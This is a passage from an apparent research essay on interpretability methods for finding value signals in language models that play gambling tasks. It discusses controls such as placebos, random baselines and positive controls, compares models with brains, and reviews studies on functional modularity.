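| Trial number and balance | Removes whatever these two quantities predict | Progress through the game, or wealth |
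| Independent sum and difference | Uses odds such as 10/50, 90/50, 50/90 and 50/10 | Preference instead of value |
| Placebo | Varies a detail that should not matter, such as the day of the week | A method that finds a direction for any contrast |
| Random baselines | Repeats the search in an untrained network and a partly random SAE | Information from the prompt or the method |
| Held-out tasks | Fits the probe on one game and tests it on another | Dependence on one game's wording or payoffs |
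| Random directions | Adds and subtracts random vectors of equal size at the same layers | General disruption |
| Unrelated tasks | Measures arithmetic and recall under the same ablation | General damage |

*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* shows how to run the first check on many games at once. The researchers measure how well neural activity matches behaviour in each session and add up the results. They then re-pair neural activity and behaviour across sessions at random 1,000 times, recomputing the total each time. If the signal is real, the correct pairing should give a larger total than nearly all the random ones. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses simulated sessions for some variables instead. Both methods suit language models because new games are easy to generate.

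Designing games in which trial number doesn't matter is better than removing its effect afterwards. In the 80-trial example, trial number explains 75% of the variation in the first option's value, so removing it would also remove most of any real value signal. Starting half of the games with the other option ahead and varying when the options swap would break the link between trial number and value. Balance is harder to separate from value, because a player who wins more also has more money. To help separate them, an experimenter can start games with different balances, or add a gift or a fine unrelated to the decks.

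In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) built directions for two causes of jealousy, a rival's superiority and the importance of the skill to oneself. As a placebo, they built a third direction for whether an event took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If the weekday direction had predicted jealousy as well as the others, the method would have been suspect. They also removed the overlap between directions and steered the model both ways along them. In a gambling study, card colour could serve as the placebo.

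In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, Lin (2025) recommends that held-out tasks use new items absent from the training data and vary the wording and format. A probe trained to detect value in reversal games should therefore be tested on an Iowa gambling task with new names and payoffs.

The comparison is weaker when there are fewer random directions. If the chosen direction is no different from the random ones, it will still have the largest effect one time in four with three random directions, and one time in 21 with twenty. Lowering that chance to one in a hundred takes 99 random directions. The slot-machine study used between three and twenty.

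The table also needs a positive control, a system in which the search should succeed. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems with known workings. Xie, Chen and colleagues have now provided one for this question by specifying the weights of a transformer that performs TD learning. A good method should find the prediction error in that network, but not in one built to copy the choice that led to the best past result.

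### How a model at play differs from a brain

Even a study that passed every check would have to account for differences between people and models. People playing the Iowa task have to carry an impression of each deck from card to card, but a language model could compare the decks afresh on each turn from the record in its prompt, without keeping a running value. So even if a probe finds no lasting value signal, the model may still evaluate its options at the moment of choice. To test whether the model keeps a summary of earlier trials, an experimenter could block attention from the latest tokens to those trials. If the trials still affected the model's choices, later activations must have carried a summary of them.

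Reward also differs, because a model receives only a line of text such as "you won $100". It does not get hungry or full, and it has no use for the money. Rudebeck and colleagues tested value in monkeys by letting them eat as much as they wanted of one food, which made that food less valuable to them. A rough equivalent would be to tell the model that blue points no longer count and see whether a supposed value signal falls for decks that give blue points. If the signal still tracked the number of points, it would be a poor candidate for value.

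Disturbing dopamine can affect behaviour long after the disturbance ends, because dopamine alters connections between neurons. A model's weights stay fixed during a game, so an edit to its activations can affect later trials only through the resulting choices recorded in the prompt, or through activations that the software stored to avoid recomputing them. Experimenters should therefore report whether they recomputed the activations for the earlier part of the prompt after an edit.

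Written reasoning also makes probes and feature removal harder to interpret. If a model writes that deck B has lost $25 a card on average, a probe at the final token may detect little more than a copy of that figure. Removing a feature there may have no effect, because the model can read the figure again. To test whether the model relies on the text, an experimenter could change the figure and continue the run. If the choice changes with it, the model is using the text for at least part of its computation.

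A language model can't slowly adapt to a lesion as a monkey can, but other parts of the network may compensate immediately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one changes nothing. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the removed part was irrelevant.

However, models allow much cleaner experiments than brains do. Surgeons who removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction also cut fibres from other regions, whereas an edit to a model changes only the numbers the experimenter selects. The experimenter can undo the edit completely and replay the same game from the same random seed, so any difference in the next choice comes from the edit. The edit can still disrupt later layers that use those numbers for other purposes. Complete access to a model makes good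 controls easy to run, but researchers still have to choose the right ones. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, and it did not make their methods informative.

### Whether functions have separate places in a model

Searching for a value system makes sense only if models keep different functions at least partly separate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people.

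For each task, the team wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference in answers and selected the top 0.1%. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The team then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative prompt and tested the model on the other tasks.

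| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Average over all task pairs | 25.9 | 2.5 |

This test should also have been run on the Donkey Kong transistors, and here the damage was clearly selective. Some of the gap may come from near-duplicates, since the formal tasks include the same arithmetic in several formats. Shared vocabulary could also group tasks together, but the team found that prompt similarity did not explain all of the overlap. GPT-2, a much older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

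In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features that respond to similar tasks in the small Gemma2-2B model into 270 "parcels", then linked the parcels to abilities such as language understanding. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Matched parcels in different models were more alike than random ones, but often only partly similar in function.

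These results support a coarse map of functions. They are weaker evidence about individual features, because comparing the parcels with random groups tests the grouping and not the SAE itself. Repeating the analysis with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would show how much the map depends on what the SAE has learned.

Neither map shows that a model has a separate system for value. The 46 tasks include no gambling, and value is a narrower target than a whole domain of reasoning. But Han and colleagues' method would suit the Iowa task well. The paired prompts could record the same game with the results of decks B and C swapped, so that the better choice changes. The experimenter would select the neurons that matter most for the choice, ablate them, and test the model on reversal learning, gambles with stated odds, and arithmetic.

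If performance fell on the two gambling tasks but not on arithmetic, the model would have something like the separation between value and mental control that Glascher found in people with brain damage. If performance fell just as much on arithmetic, the neurons would more likely be part of a general system for working with numbers.
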